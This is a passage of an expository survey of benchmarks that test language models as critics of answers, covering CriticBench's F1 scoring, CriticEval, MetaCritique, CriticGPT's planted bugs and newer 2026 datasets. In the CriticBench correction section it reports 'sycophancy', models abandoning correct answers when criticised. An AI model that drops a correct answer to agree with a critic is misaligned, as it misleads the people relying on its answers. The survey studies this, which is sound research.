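Small and medium-sized models did no better than guessing. The largest PaLM-2 model did better on two of the three datasets, but reached only 54.14% on the programs. When PaLM-2 models judged their own answers to TruthfulQA, they stayed near chance at every size. Luo and colleagues suggest that if a model answers wrongly because it learned something false, the same error will also mislead it as a critic, whereas it may catch an arithmetic slip when it checks the answer. Models also judged answers less accurately on questions where their own repeated attempts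 disagreed, which is consistent with the link between solving and judging on JudgeBench.

From here on, CriticBench means the benchmark by Lin and colleagues.

### The answers and their labels

CriticBench has 3,825 questions from 15 datasets in five domains. Eight models answered them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, which is derived from LLaMA-2), and Lin and colleagues sampled one answer per question. A program compared each answer with the official one, and GPT-4 then assessed it separately. When the two disagreed, a person decided whether the answer was correct.

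This procedure catches some errors that an answer key alone would miss, including two in answers that JudgeBench would have counted as correct. One question asks how long two machines take to make ten yo-yos. The solution calculates 120 minutes but then picks option C, 36 minutes, which happens to be right. The checking program accepted it, GPT-4 objected, and the final label is "wrong". Another task was to write a program that keeps the words in a sentence whose length is a prime number. The submitted program passed every test but recognised only the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would drop an 11-letter word. It was also labelled "wrong".

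However, nobody had to review an answer that both the program and GPT-4 accepted. If GPT-4 missed a reasoning error behind a correct result, the label stayed "correct", and GPT-4 could be scored as right for missing the same error again when tested as a critic. This may inflate GPT-4's score a little, though probably not enough to explain its large lead.

### What the F1 score rewards

Lin and colleagues score critiques by F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the flagged answers that really are wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong answers that the critic flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

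F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a share *w* of answers is wrong and a critic flags a share *q* of all answers at random. Its precision is *w* and its recall is *q*, so its F1 is 2*wq*/(*w* + *q*). On CriticBench, where *w* is 51.63%, a critic that flips a coin scores 50.8, the paper's baseline. But F1 rises with *q*, so a critic that flags every answer without reading it scores 68.1.

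CriticBench tested fifteen models with a few worked examples in the prompt (the few-shot setting). GPT-4 scored 86.04. Mistral's open model Mixtral-8×7B came second with 63.98, so every model except GPT-4 did worse than a critic that always objects. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than that critic, scoring 69.94, when the prompt asked for a verdict without an analysis.

The same calculation gives a baseline for each domain:

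| Domain | Answers | Correct at the start | F1 for flagging everything | GPT-4 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,304 | 33.51% | 79.9 | 92.55 | 72.43 |
| Commonsense | 1,129 | 55.98% | 61.1 | 71.56 | 62.96 |
| Symbolic | 646 | 65.48% | 51.3 | 90.75 | 64.49 |
| Code | 464 | 37.07% | 77.2 | 91.36 | 73.13 |
| Algorithmic | 282 | 65.96% | 50.8 | 63.51 | 50.29 |

A critic that scores below 68.1 may still have some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, because F1 also penalises missed wrong answers. With the verdict-only prompt, for example, Vicuna-13B flagged 22.04% of the answers and scored 40.99. When the prompt also asked for an analysis, it flagged only 4.8% and scored 11.84, which the paper reports as 39 points below random guessing. These figures imply that about 69% of its flags were right with the first prompt and about 70% with the second, compared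 with 52% for random flags. Nearly all of the fall in its score therefore came from flagging fewer answers.

*DeepCritic* uses a different F1 that avoids both problems. It takes the harmonic mean of the accuracy on wrong solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a critic that flags everything gets 0% on the correct solutions and scores zero. In one version, the critic also has to name the first wrong step in a faulty solution, so it can't score well just by flagging solutions as wrong. This still falls far short of grading the critique itself.

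CriticBench's F1 scores only the verdict in a critique. In fact, seven of the ten models that took both zero-shot tests (tests without worked examples) had a higher F1 when the prompt asked only for a verdict. LLaMA-2-70B chat scored 67.64 without an analysis and 53.20 with one. The first score is close to the 68.1 a model would get by flagging everything, so LLaMA may have flagged almost everything.

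Lin and colleagues score only the verdict because detailed criteria for critiques don't carry over from one task to another, human graders are expensive, and GPT-4 makes mistakes as a grader and could not fairly grade itself. They also argue that deciding whether there is an error matters most in reasoning tasks. That is reasonable if the verdict will be used to filter answers, but revising an answer requires more information.

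### Correcting the answers

At the start, 48.37% of the answers were correct. The model under test then critiqued and revised each answer, and its score is the share of answers that were correct after revision. With worked examples, 11 of the 15 models lowered that share. GPT-3.5 and the two versions of Mixtral raised it by 1 to 3 points, and GPT-4 raised it to 69.96%.

The score after revision is the starting score plus the wrong answers the model fixed, minus the correct ones it spoiled. The total doesn't show how large each part is. LLaMA-2-7B chat finished at 38.51%, a net loss of 9.86 points, so it must have spoiled at least a fifth of its correct answers and may have fixed some wrong ones. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains small models to handle critical feedback on scientific questions, reports the two parts separately. It calls useful changes "correction" and harmful ones "sycophancy",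 because a model that gives up a correct answer when criticized is too agreeable. On Qwen3.5-4B, its training raised average accuracy after feedback from 38.15% to 51.49%, while several standard methods reached 39% to 42%.

Lin and colleagues also had the models revise only the answers labelled wrong. Correct answers stayed unchanged, so the score couldn't fall below 48.37%, the share of answers that were already correct. GPT-4 reached 74.80% by fixing about half of the wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 reached 61.22% by fixing a quarter. The weakest model, LLaMA-2-13B, fixed about 5%.

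In a side experiment, Tang and colleagues used only wrong answers, so accuracy started at 0% and every correct answer at the end was a wrong answer the model had fixed. Models fixed up to 80% of the wrong answers to easy questions but fewer than 20% on the hardest mathematics sets. These figures are easier to interpret than GPT-4's 74.80%, most of which it would have scored without changing any answers.

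Neither design measures how much the critique contributed. The same model writes the critique and the revision, and it may ignore the critique and solve the problem again. When GPT-4 answered the CriticBench questions from scratch, it got 74.33% right, which is higher than its score with ordinary revisions and half a point below its score when it revised only the wrong answers.

Even that half point probably overstates the benefit. A fair comparison would replace only the wrong answers with GPT-4's fresh answers. If GPT-4's fresh answers were right on every question that already had a correct answer, they would also be right on another 25.96% of all questions, and the total would again be 74.33%. But GPT-4 presumably gets some of the already correct questions wrong, so more of its successes must fall on questions where the first answer was wrong. If it were right on 90% of the already correct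 questions, replacing the wrong answers would bring the total to about 79%, which is higher than critique and revision achieved. Saunders and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022, when the best of eight revisions without a critique appeared to beat revision with a critique.

Lin and colleagues say that the stronger models, from LLaMA-2-70B up to GPT-4, do worse when they revise the wrong answers than when they answer afresh, and infer that the wrong answers still influence them. Their table shows worse results from revising for four of the six models, but GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B chat did slightly better. A test for this influence should compare how often a model succeeds on the initially wrong questions with and without seeing the old answer, and the published totals don't include that comparison.

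The effect of training is also less clear than the paper suggests. The chat versions of LLaMA-2, which had further training on human preferences, beat the base versions at critique at all three sizes. The paper concludes that they were consistently better at correction too, but in the ordinary few-shot test all three scored 2 to 4 points below their base models. They came out ahead only when they revised only wrong answers, probably because they otherwise changed too many correct ones.

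### How closely the three abilities go together

Lin and colleagues report a linear relation among answering, critiquing and correcting, with the clearest link between answering and critiquing. Their few-shot results for 15 models are enough to work out the correlations:

| Pair of scores | All 15 models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering and critiquing | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Answering and correcting | 0.87 | 0.88 |
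| Critiquing and correcting | 0.75 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. GPT-4 is so far ahead on every task that including it raises two of the three correlations. Without GPT-4, a model's ability to solve the problems is a good predictor of how well it corrects answers, but its F1 as a critic is a rather poor one.

One would expect this if the models mostly corrected answers by solving the problems again, but it is weak evidence. With 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with true values from slightly below zero to almost 0.8, and several of the models are closely related. The flaws of F1 also make it a worse predictor of correction. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had the lowest critique score, 25.78, but came seventh in correction. If it flagged too few answers as wrong, it would have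 scored badly as a critic but also left most of the correct answers intact.

Training experiments can test the link more directly. In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B to check solutions step by step and revise them from the first faulty step. They kept a critique of a wrong solution for training only if the revision that followed reached the right answer. Afterwards the model's accuracy without any critique also rose, by about two points on GSM8K, to 91.7%, and by about seven on MATH500, a set of competition problems, to 57.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that critiquing and solving problems reinforce each other. But the training data included corrected solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo had written many of the critiques and revisions, so part of the gain may come from ordinary practice at mathematics.

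The trained model's verdicts were more useful than its advice on the harder problems. Repeated critique and revision raised its MATH500 score by only 0.2 points, from 57.6% to 57.8%. When the model instead wrote 512 solutions to each problem, discarded those it judged wrong, and took the most common answer among the rest, it scored 68.4%, compared with 65.4% without the filter. Luo and colleagues had used the same kind of filter on GSM8K, where it raised PaLM-2's score from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%. A filter uses only the verdict, so these gains don't show whether the critiques were sound.

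### Counting objects and writing code

CriticBench's algorithmic tasks require close attention to detail. Most ask the model to count the objects in a list, and the rest ask it to repeat a phrase under odd rules, such as dropping every word that starts with a vowel on alternate repetitions. Lin and colleagues contrast these tasks with code, which they see as depending on logic. They find that models are worse at critiquing than at answering on algorithmic tasks, but better at critiquing on mathematics and code.

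This comparison treats F1 and accuracy as if they were on the same scale, which they aren't. A critic that flagged everything would show much the same contrast, with an F1 of 79.9 in mathematics and 50.8 on the algorithmic tasks. But these baselines don't explain why some strong models did so badly. GPT-3.5 answered 90.43% of the algorithmic questions correctly, yet its F1 as a critic was 46.15, lower than if it had flagged everything. It could have done far better by working out its own answer and comparing it with the one it was judging.

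GPT-3.5's revisions lowered accuracy on the algorithmic tasks from 65.96% to 58.16%, although the model could solve nine in ten of the questions from scratch. On code, its revisions raised accuracy from 37.07% to 61.85%. GPT-4's revisions raised accuracy on the algorithmic tasks, but only to 77.66%, compared with the 94.68% it scored from scratch. Code was the only domain where GPT-4 did better by revising (76.29%) than by answering from scratch (74.57%), and only slightly.

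So seeing the old answer can lower a capable model's score, and this happened more on the counting tasks than on code. Whether detail and logic are the cause is less clear, because each category has only two datasets, and 250 of the 282 algorithmic questions come from the counting set. The code answers also started out much worse, so there were more errors to fix and fewer correct answers to spoil. Phi-2 is an exception to Lin and colleagues' claim that correction helps with code whenever a model can write better programs than the ones it receives. It solved 50.22% of the coding problems from scratch, but its revisions lowered the score to 35.34%.

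### Right on one task and wrong on another

For each model, Lin and colleagues counted the questions on which it succeeded at one, two or all three of the tasks. The overlap was far from complete, though it grew with model size. On many questions, the models failed to reach the right answer either by answering or by correcting, but judged the existing answer correctly. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have knowledge they don't express when they answer or correct.

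Some of the apparent knowledge that shows up only in critique must be luck, because about half of all guessed verdicts are correct. To find real unexpressed knowledge, one would have to show that the model's verdicts beat chance on the questions it can't solve.

Models also do the reverse, answering and revising correctly but giving the wrong verdict in between. Lin and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but a model could easily reach a correct revision without help from its critique. It might wrongly flag a correct answer, work through the problem again, and get the same result, or it might approve a wrong answer and then fix it anyway.

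### Who can judge whom

Lin and colleagues also broke the critique scores down by the model that wrote the answer. Stronger models were better critics, and critics scored higher on answers from weaker models, perhaps because the mistakes were more obvious. Some weak models critiqued a strong model's answers nearly as well as the strong model itself did, or even better.

F1 exaggerates the second pattern because it rises with the share of wrong answers. GPT-4 answers about 26% of the questions wrongly and LLaMA-2-7B about 68%. If the benchmark's answers are wrong at similar rates, a critic that flags every answer as wrong gets an F1 of about 41 on GPT-4's answers and 81 on LLaMA's. Any critic that flags many answers will therefore appear better at judging weak models.

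Luo and colleagues provide better evidence for the same claim. They began with one correct and one incorrect answer for each question and generator, and they measured plain accuracy. A generator's error rate therefore had much less effect on the score. Larger PaLM-2 models were still generally good at judging the answers of smaller ones. This agrees with the concern from JudgeBench that verdicts are least reliable when the generator is at least as strong as the judge.

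The finding about self-critique is less certain. A strong model makes fewer and subtler mistakes, so a low score on its own answers could reflect the difficulty of critiquing them, the low error rate, or a real inability to spot its own errors. Separating these explanations would require comparing critics of equal ability on the same answers. The zero-shot prompts make the finding even harder to interpret, because they instruct every critic to review "your previous answer" even when another model wrote it.

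### Newer models on the same answers

The models in the original study date from 2024 or earlier, and several are far weaker than today's small open models. Lan, Zhang and colleagues, who also created CriticEval, tested a slightly newer group on CriticBench in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024). They used prompts without worked examples and reported only the critique F1.

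| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (the original result) | 78.75 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.80 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.86 |
| InternLM2-7B after their training | 75.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.71 |
| *Flagging everything* | *68.1* |
| Auto-J-13B, trained to critique | 67.41 |
| GPT-3.5 (the original result) | 51.44 |
| InternLM2-7B before their training | 24.71 |

Open models nearly matched GPT-4 within months. Llama-3-8B barely beats the critic that flags everything, and does slightly worse than it in mathematics and code. None of these is a reasoning model like those that did best on JudgeBench, so the table is weak evidence of what current models could score.

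The InternLM2 result shows that training can change F1 greatly, and that F1 only loosely tracks the quality of the written critiques. Lan and colleagues first trained the model on critiques that GPT-4 had assembled from the best points of four models, which raised its F1 from 24.71 to 75.15. They then used reinforcement learning to make its critiques more accurate, which added only half a point to its F1 but raised GPT-4's average grade for its written critiques on CriticEval from 5.71 to 6.07 out of 10.

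Comparing Llama-3-8B with GPT-3.5 leads to a similar conclusion. Their written critiques received almost the same grade on CriticEval, 5.04 and 5.06, although their F1 scores on CriticBench differed by 19 points. The two benchmarks use different questions, and GPT-3.5 may have lost much of its F1 through caution, as Vicuna did. But if verdicts were a good stand-in for critiques, two models so far apart in F1 should also have differed noticeably in their critique grades.

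*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) combines CriticBench and CriticEval into a single test of critics. In its main experiments, a trained critic critiques an answer, and the separate model that wrote the answer revises it. The critic therefore can't raise its score by silently solving the problem during the revision, although the other model could still solve it then and raise the critic's score.

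## CriticEval and MetaCritique: grading the text of a critique

Verdict scores don't measure the quality of a critique's text, so some benchmarks grade the text directly. Researchers who need thousands of grades usually have another language model do the grading. In *CriticEval*, GPT-4 grades each critique out of 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that people have checked. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes MetaCritique, which splits a critique into separate claims, then measures how many are true and how much of a reference critique they cover.

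### CriticEval's tasks and references

CriticEval tests four abilities, which it calls dimensions.

| Dimension | What the model does | Score against a known label | Does GPT-4 grade the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Critiques one answer and scores it | Correlation with people's scores | Yes |
| Comparison | Critiques two answers and picks one | Share of pairs with the right choice in both orders | Yes |
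| Correction | Revises an answer using feedback | Share of answers that are right after revision (mathematics and code) | Yes (the other five tasks) |
| Meta-feedback | Rates a critique of an answer | Correlation with people's ratings | No |

In the correction test, the model works from human-checked feedback, so its score reflects how well it uses a good critique, not how well it writes one.

CriticEval has nine tasks, with about 100 inputs each: translation, question answering, general chat, summarising, responding safely to harmful requests, two kinds of mathematics (reasoning in words and writing a program) and two kinds of code review (with and without the results of running the code). For mathematics and code, the developers chose only problems that some models with 70 billion parameters had failed to solve. They collected answers of low, medium and high quality from various models,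 and added correct answers for every task except code review with execution results.

GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, using the official solutions for mathematics and code, and human annotators revised them. The average revision rate was 25% for feedback, 35% for comparisons and 48% for corrections. The developers preferred this to having people write the critiques from scratch because people working alone had missed obvious or severe problems in a trial, and because 3,608 critiques would have cost $28,864 at the $8 each that an earlier project had paid.

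To grade a new critique, GPT-4 reads it alongside the reference, writes out its reasoning, and gives a grade from 1 to 10. The reference's grade is fixed at 8 as a common point of comparison.

### Do GPT-4's grades agree with people's?

CriticEval checked this with the meta-feedback test, in which models rate critiques that people have also rated. It compared the models' ratings with the people's using Spearman correlation, scaled so that 100 means both rank the critiques in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

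| Grader | With the reference critique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 79.03 | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.18 | 47.26 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 38.97 | 22.35 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 36.88 | 19.88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.28 | 16.38 |

The reference helped three of the four models a great deal but barely helped GPT-3.5-turbo. A grader apparently needs some ability of its own before it can use a reference. In a second check on 450 outputs from five models, GPT-4 with the reference reached 70.27 for comparisons and 82.10 for corrections, while people reached 76.55 and 87.04.

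These figures support using the grades to rank critics that differ widely in quality. They are weaker evidence for ranking close ones, because a correlation over outputs of very mixed quality can be high even if the grader can't separate two good critiques. The developers concede that GPT-4 is less precise than human annotators but defend it as the best compromise between cost and quality. They also checked whether GPT-4 favours longer critiques, a common fault of LLM judges, and found no sign of this when it had the concise references for comparison.

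### Accurate scores and good text

CriticEval measures both the accuracy of a critic's scores and the quality of its text, so its results can be used to check how well one predicts the other. The table gives both measures for the feedback dimension.

| Model | Grade for the text (1–10) | Correlation of its scores with people's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 63.54 |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.03 | 58.61 |
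| Claude-instant-1 | 5.88 | 42.78 |
| Qwen-72B | 5.57 | 42.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 51.44 |
| Qwen-14B | 4.81 | 14.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.70 | 43.66 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.12 | 32.79 |

Across the 13 models in CriticEval's main results, the correlation between the two columns works out at 0.71, or 0.68 without GPT-4-turbo. Models that score answers accurately tend to write better critiques, but with only 13 models the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.9, and there are large exceptions. Qwen-14B and Mistral-7B wrote critiques of nearly equal quality, but Qwen-14B's scores had no statistically significant relation to people's. UltraRM-13B, a scalar reward model that writes no critiques, reached 52.33 in the scoring column, slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo.

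GPT-4-turbo's lead should be discounted somewhat, because the model graded its own critiques against references that began as its own drafts, and annotators accepted most of the feedback drafts. The human scores in the right-hand column also began as GPT-4 ratings, which people then adjusted. The pass rate after correction doesn't depend on GPT-4's ratings. On that measure, GPT-4-turbo led GPT-3.5-turbo by only 69.67% to 64.00%, although correcting an answer is a different skill from critiquing one.

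Text grades for feedback averaged 4.92 on the five language tasks and 3.19 on mathematics and code. They averaged 5.14 for critiques of low-quality answers and 4.66 for critiques of high-quality ones, whose errors were more often subtle. Critiques most often failed by overlooking errors or giving no useful suggestion for fixing them.

### Does better feedback lead to better corrections?

In CriticEval, two models revised the mathematics and code answers using feedback from three sources. The figures are the shares of answers that were correct after revision.

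| Source of the feedback | InternLM2-20B revises | Llama-2-70B revises |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.15% | 5.33% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.33% | 12.47% |
| Human-checked reference | 50.50% | 42.34% |

CriticEval concludes that critiques with higher grades lead to better corrections. The grades do put the critiques in the right order, but they don't predict the size of the gains. The paper grades InternLM2-20B's feedback on these tasks at 7.53, just below the reference's 8. That is inconsistent with the model's overall average of 6.03, which implies a grade of about 5.0 here. If so, the pass rate rose by 3 to 7 points between Llama's grade of 2.24 and InternLM2's 5.0, and by 30 to 40 points between 5.0 and the reference's 8.

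Much of the second step may come from the official solutions. Annotators removed direct mentions of them from the reference feedback, but the feedback may still have been more useful because its writers knew the right answer and could name the exact line that failed and the value it should contain.

Averaged across all the models tested, 43.66% of corrections on mathematics and code passed with human-checked feedback, 14.44% with no feedback, and 13.01% with the model's own feedback. Writing a critique first did not help most of these models on these problems, where a program could check the result. On the language tasks, where GPT-4 graded the corrections, a model's own feedback raised the average grade slightly, from 5.16 to 5.48.

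### MetaCritique: counting the claims

MetaCritique measures false statements and omissions in a critique separately, in three steps. A single grade of 6 doesn't show which of these faults a critique has.

First, GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review. Next, it splits both the reference critique and the critique being graded into atomic information units, the smallest statements that make sense alone. "The date is wrong and the summary is too long" contains two. Finally, GPT-4 makes a yes-or-no decision about each unit, with a written reason:

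- For precision, it decides whether each unit of the graded critique is true, using the question, the answer and the reference answer. Precision is the share of true units.
- For recall, it decides whether the graded critique states or implies each unit of the reference critique. Recall is the share of reference units covered.

F1 combines precision and recall with the formula that CriticBench uses, applied here to the claims in one critique instead of the verdicts on many answers.

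Suppose the question is who first walked on the Moon and when, and a model answers: "Buzz Aldrin, in July 1968, followed by Michael Collins." The reference critique makes five points: the year is wrong; the right year is 1969; Neil Armstrong was first; Aldrin was second; and Collins stayed in orbit. The critique being graded makes four claims:

| Claim | True? | Covers a point in the reference? |
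|---|---|---|
| The year is wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Neil Armstrong was first | Yes | Yes |
| The answer doesn't name the landing site | Yes | No |
| The month should be June | No | No |

Three of the four claims are true, so precision is 3/4 = 0.75. They cover two of the five reference points, so recall is 2/5 = 0.40. F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.40 / (0.75 + 0.40) = 0.52.

The same method gives critiques A and B of the pen problem different precision scores. Critique B contains one true unit, that the solution is wrong, and one false unit, that the 5 should be added, so its precision is 0.5. Critique A's precision is 1.

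### How far MetaCritique can be trusted

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions with flawed answers, drawn from 16 datasets in question answering, reasoning, entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and summarising. Each answer had one critique by a person and two by language models. Two postgraduate students did the same yes-or-no grading as GPT-4, and a third resolved disagreements between the two students.

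GPT-4 matched the students' labels on 88% to 89% of the precision decisions and 85% to 87% of the recall decisions. Another student, who labelled a sample of 100 units, did about as well, at 85% to 90%. Without a separately written reference answer, GPT-4's accuracy on precision fell by about 3 points for human critiques and 6 for model critiques. Judging was also easier on JudgeBench when the judge had the right answer.

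For whole critiques, MetaCritique's F1 correlated with the F1 computed from the students' labels at 0.84 for human critiques and 0.89 for model critiques. When GPT-4 instead graded each critique from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39. This comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human score uses MetaCritique's own formula and the same GPT-4 references. The result shows that GPT-4 can carry out the procedure about as a person would, but not that people who graded the critiques freely would agree with its scores.

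A revision test provides more independent evidence. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise answers using the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring of two critiques, then had GPT-4 and people compare the revisions. Both preferred the revisions based on the higher-scoring critiques. F1 identified the more helpful critique more reliably than precision or recall alone. But GPT-4 was the only reviser, and weaker models might benefit less.

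Critics' scores depend heavily on recall. Human critiques had the highest precision, 83.19%, but their F1 of 64.02% was lower than GPT-3.5's 68.72% and the 71.14% of the trained critic Auto-J. Auto-J made more false claims than people did, but covered 70.65% of the reference units, compared with 60.65% for people. Human critiques contained 3.31 units on average, while model critiques contained 8.10 and the GPT-4 references 7.02. A person who names only the one error that matters may therefore score lower than a model that writes as much as GPT-4 does.

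### Planting the bug in advance

A reference critique is more reliable when its writer inserted the error it describes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used this method to train and test CriticGPT, a code critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They were also told to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

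Raters then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique on seven-point scales for whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and how good it was overall. They agreed much more about the planted bug than about the other questions. They also agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of a planted bug than on ordinary low-rated code without one, where they often disagreed.

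CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught far more planted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented more bugs than people did, and critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

The researchers could adjust this balance. Their method generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

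reward-model score + λ × number of passages commented on

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. They didn't know which setting would be best for training, since finding out would require a separate training run for each. MetaCritique's F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but nothing in these results suggests that equal weight is right for someone who has to act on the critique. One invented bug could cost a programmer an afternoon, while a missed one could cost far more or nothing.

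McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT learned not to report several kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A critic could therefore improve on this test while becoming less thorough on ordinary code.

The study also compared critiques with bare verdicts by training separate models to predict only whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Saunders and colleagues had worried about models that recognise flaws they can't describe, but here critics described flaws that a model trained only for verdicts had missed. Because the verdicts and critiques came from different models, the result doesn't show that a single judge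 would describe a flaw its own verdict missed.

In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. The critiques did not significantly help them, because the critics couldn't find the bugs either. The critics' success on planted bugs did not carry over to problems that ChatGPT could solve only after many attempts.

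### Valid points that the reference lacks

No reference lists every fair criticism. In the Moon example, the claim about the landing site is true but isn't in the reference. MetaCritique counts it towards precision, so it helps the score slightly. Several methods from 2026 treat such a claim differently. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 turn human feedback into a checklist and match each item to at most one claim in the critique. The score is

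F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of items on the checklist. With two full matches, four claims and five reference points, the Moon critique scores 4/9 = 0.44. If it made one more true claim that the reference lacks, its *EnGRICH* score would fall to 4/10 = 0.40, while its MetaCritique score would rise from 0.52 to 0.53.

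Wang and colleagues also compute precision as the share of claims that match a human critique, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) requires one-to-one matches too. This rule discourages padding, because a critic can't gain by listing every minor fault, but it treats a new insight the same as an invented error. It is suitable for testing whether a judge has the same reasons as people, and less suitable for testing a critic that may notice more than they did.

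Sun and colleagues accept that recall doesn't work for creative tasks, where good critics may suggest different improvements and nobody can list them all. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar problem with critiques of photographs. Similarity to critiques from an online photography forum was a poor measure of quality, and a single LLM judge wasn't a reliable substitute.

CriticEval acknowledges another weakness in its references. On open-ended tasks such as chat, GPT-4's draft influences the annotators who revise it, so they may accept its choice of what to discuss. The planned remedy is to replace a reference whenever a newer model writes a better critique. That would improve the references, but someone would still have to decide which critique is better.

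### Grading the reasons directly

Some newer datasets use no reference critique. For *Counsel*, a dataset of critiques of AI agents, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models check each step an agent took in customer-service and data-science coding tasks. When a model flagged an error, a professional data scientist labelled the critique: the location and explanation were both right, the location was right but the explanation was poor, or the model should not have flagged the step.

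The strongest judge was right about the location for about 88% of its flags and about the explanation for 65%. So it gave a poor reason for roughly a quarter of the errors it correctly flagged (23 of 88). This is one of the most direct measurements of how often a correct verdict comes with a poor critique, and it comes from realistic work. The annotators could see how the whole task turned out, and their labels agreed well on a trial batch, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, Pisupati and colleagues saved time by having them review only the steps that a model had flagged, so the results measure precision but not recall, and a judge that missed most errors could still do well.

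*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that have no agreed answer, mostly in philosophy. Experts rated 951 critiques of short arguments for how central the disputed point is, how strongly the critique attacks it, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is, and how much of it is irrelevant. One critique of an argument for approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, received near-perfect marks for correctness and clarity. A precision score alone would have put it near the top, but its overall rating was only about 0.3 out of 1, because the point it attacked was not very central and the attack was only moderately strong.

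Researchers can also use the same dataset to test models as graders, by having a model rate the critiques and comparing its ratings with the experts'. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques say the argument fails. The first places the moral element in the first premise, which is wrong because that premise only reports a belief. The second correctly places it in the premise that all her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true.

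Three experts rated the first critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, and the second between 0.95 and 1. But Anthropic's Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It accepted a bad reason for a correct conclusion, which is the mistake that grading the text should catch. Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally rated the critiques better, but that extra reasoning before the answer didn't usually help. They also warn that a model could do well by recognising style, because the model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and the experts' long ones are nearly always strong.

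*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) relies less on the grader's ability because it requires evidence. A critique counts as valid only if it comes with a "witness", such as a failing test, a counterexample or an internal contradiction, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. Checking that a program fails on a given input is much easier than finding the input. The method also accepts complaints that a question is ambiguous or that an answer leaves out steps needed to check it. A witness establishes a fault, but a failing test doesn't show which line the generator should change.

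Lan and colleagues used GPT-4 to rank pairs of critiques when they built training data for critics. GPT-4 sorted each point in a critique into one of seven quality classes, and the totals determined which critique was better. Because they expected some of these rankings to be wrong, they had four small models each revise the answer eight times per critique. They kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 preferred also led to better revisions on average. For most tasks a reward model scored the revisions, but for mathematics they checked the final answers.

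## RealCritic: scoring a critique by the corrected answer

CriticBench credits a critique whenever its verdict matches the label. The graduate students who checked critiques for Tang and colleagues also recorded how often such critiques were good. They read one model's critiques of solutions to 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

| Verdict | Good critique | Poor critique | Share of the row that is good |
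|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | 55.3% | 26.0% | 68% |
| Doesn't match the label | 14.6% | 4.1% | 78% |

The data don't support the conclusion that critiques with wrong verdicts are better than critiques with right ones, even though the last column seems to suggest it. The percentages are consistent with a total of 123 critiques, of which only 23 had a wrong verdict. If the students had rejected three more of those 23, the order would have reversed. "Good" also means something different in the second row, where a critique with a wrong verdict counts as good if it doesn't contradict itself. In the pen problem, a critic could write that 3 × 12 is 34, that 34 − 5 is 29, and that the solution is therefore correct. This critique would be consistent but useless to the generator.

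The first row shows that 32 of the 100 critiques with the right verdict were poor. Given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 42%. The critic reached the correct verdict 81.3% of the time, but only 55.3% of its critiques had both a correct verdict and a sound analysis. These figures come from one model on one kind of problem, though Pisupati and colleagues found a similar share of poor reasons in critiques of AI agents.

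The rate can be much higher for weak judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge reads arguments about a proposed answer, then accepts or rejects that answer. Depending on the debate format, reviewers called 30% to 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections "lucky" because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

### One output, scored by its last part

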